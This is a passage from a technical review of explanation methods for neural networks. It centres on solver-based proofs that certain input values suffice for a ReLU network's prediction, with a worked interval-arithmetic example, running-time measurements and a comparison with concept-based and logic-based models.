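Values left out in step 4 stay free in all later steps. This solves a problem with LENp, which tests each word separately and can produce an empty rule when either of two words is enough. Elimination would drop the first word and keep the second, which is now necessary. Testing the words in the opposite order would keep the first instead, so a prediction can have several correct explanations. The method doesn't guarantee the shortest of them.

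Step 3 is the difficult part because the released values can take infinitely many combinations. The method translates the network into linear inequalities, with a variable for each ReLU unit that is either 0 or 1 and records whether the unit is active. A mixed-integer linear solver then searches for values that satisfy all the inequalities and lead to a different class. If it establishes that none exist, it has proved that the class stays the same for every possible combination.

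Gomes and colleagues avoid some of these searches with interval arithmetic. Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

o₁ = h₁ + h₂, o₂ = h₁ − h₂

The network predicts the class with the larger output. For x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so it predicts class 1.

To test whether x₂ matters, we let it vary and keep x₁ = 0.7. Then h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. A few additions and subtractions, with no solver, show that o₁ lies between 1.1 and 1.7 and o₂ between 0.4 and 1.0. The lowest possible o₁ is above the highest possible o₂, so the prediction cannot change and x₂ is unnecessary.

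If x₁ is released as well, the outputs differ by 2h₂, which is 0 whenever x₁ is no larger than x₂. Class 1 then no longer has the larger output, so x₁ has to stay fixed and the explanation is "x₁ = 0.7".

The intervals can be too wide because the calculation ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. When the intervals don't settle the question, the solver takes over, but it doesn't need a 0-or-1 variable for any unit that the intervals show is always active or always off.

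### Running times, and what the proof covers

These are some of the running times that Gomes and colleagues measured on a laptop:

| data | inputs | network | examples | 2019 method | new method | new method, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 6 layers of 6 | 15 | 1.3 s | 1.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Sonar | 60 | 8 layers of 12 | 21 | 161 s | 59 s | 2.8 s |
| Digits | 64 | 6 layers of 12 | 180 | 3,505 s | 376 s | 2.1 s |
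| MNIST | 784 | 4 layers of 8 | 20 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s | 122 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 6 layers of 8 | 20 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s | 126 s |

The new method is up to 89% faster on the larger networks but slower on several small ones. Even the largest network has fewer than 100 hidden units, and explaining one MNIST image still takes about two minutes.

In the last row, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so nearly all of the remaining 2,513 seconds was spent on other work, presumably calculating intervals and updating inequalities. Gomes and colleagues call this overhead minimal compared with the savings, but it is now the bottleneck.

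The proof is stronger than 100% fidelity on test data because it also covers inputs that nobody has observed, but only those that share the listed values exactly. An explanation that lists x₁ = 0.7 guarantees nothing about an input with x₁ = 0.69. In an image, the listed values are the brightness of individual pixels, so the explanation has the same problem as importance scores for pixels. The proof also doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

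The guarantee also has to hold for combinations of values that never occur in practice, so an explanation must include a value even if it matters only in those combinations. Gomes and colleagues do not report how many values each explanation contains, so it is unclear whether the explanations are short enough for a person to read.

### Choosing between the approaches

The table compares these methods with the entropy network:

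| method | agreement with the model | length | largest test | named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entropy network | fidelity of 79% to 99.9% | 3 to 50 terms per class | 200 classes | required |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | near-exact for one example, uncertain for a class | 1 to 14 terms per example | about 4,300 molecules in the rule-length tests | required, but can be learned and named later |
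| LogicCBM | gates are part of the model, but a reader sees only the strongest | up to 250 gates per class for birds, 600 for CIFAR-100 | over 500 classes | required |
| Neural Logic Network | rules are the model | 17 to 1,560 terms in total | about 126,000 connections | readable table columns |
| solver | proven for one prediction | not reported | under 100 hidden units | not required |

The entropy network still has an advantage when a person needs a short summary of a whole class. LogicCBMs handle many classes and can be more accurate than other bottleneck models, but a list of their strongest gates only partly explains a prediction. The Neural Logic Network is the most convincing option for a table of true-or-false facts governed by a simple rule, because its rules make the predictions. If the rule is complicated, the network's formula becomes long or inaccurate.

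A solver is most useful when a wrong explanation would have serious consequences and the network is small. It doesn't need named concepts, but they would make its explanations much easier to read. It could in principle explain an entropy network, because the layer's concept scores α̃ⱼ are constants after training. Multiplying by them is then part of a linear map, so the classifier is an ordinary ReLU network.

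In the intensive care task, this combination would remove one of the solver's main weaknesses, its need for exact input values, because the inputs are facts such as "history of stroke" that are either 0 or 1. An explanation would cover every patient who shares the listed facts, and it would have to include any concept the guarantee depends on, even one that the mask drops. The solver would also need constraints to exclude impossible patients, such as one whose age is both normal and high. With 90 inputs, the task is closer in size to Digits than to MNIST, but the running time would also depend on the number of hidden units. Gomes and colleagues did not test an entropy network, so it is not known whether the proven explanations would be as short as the formulas extracted from truth tables.
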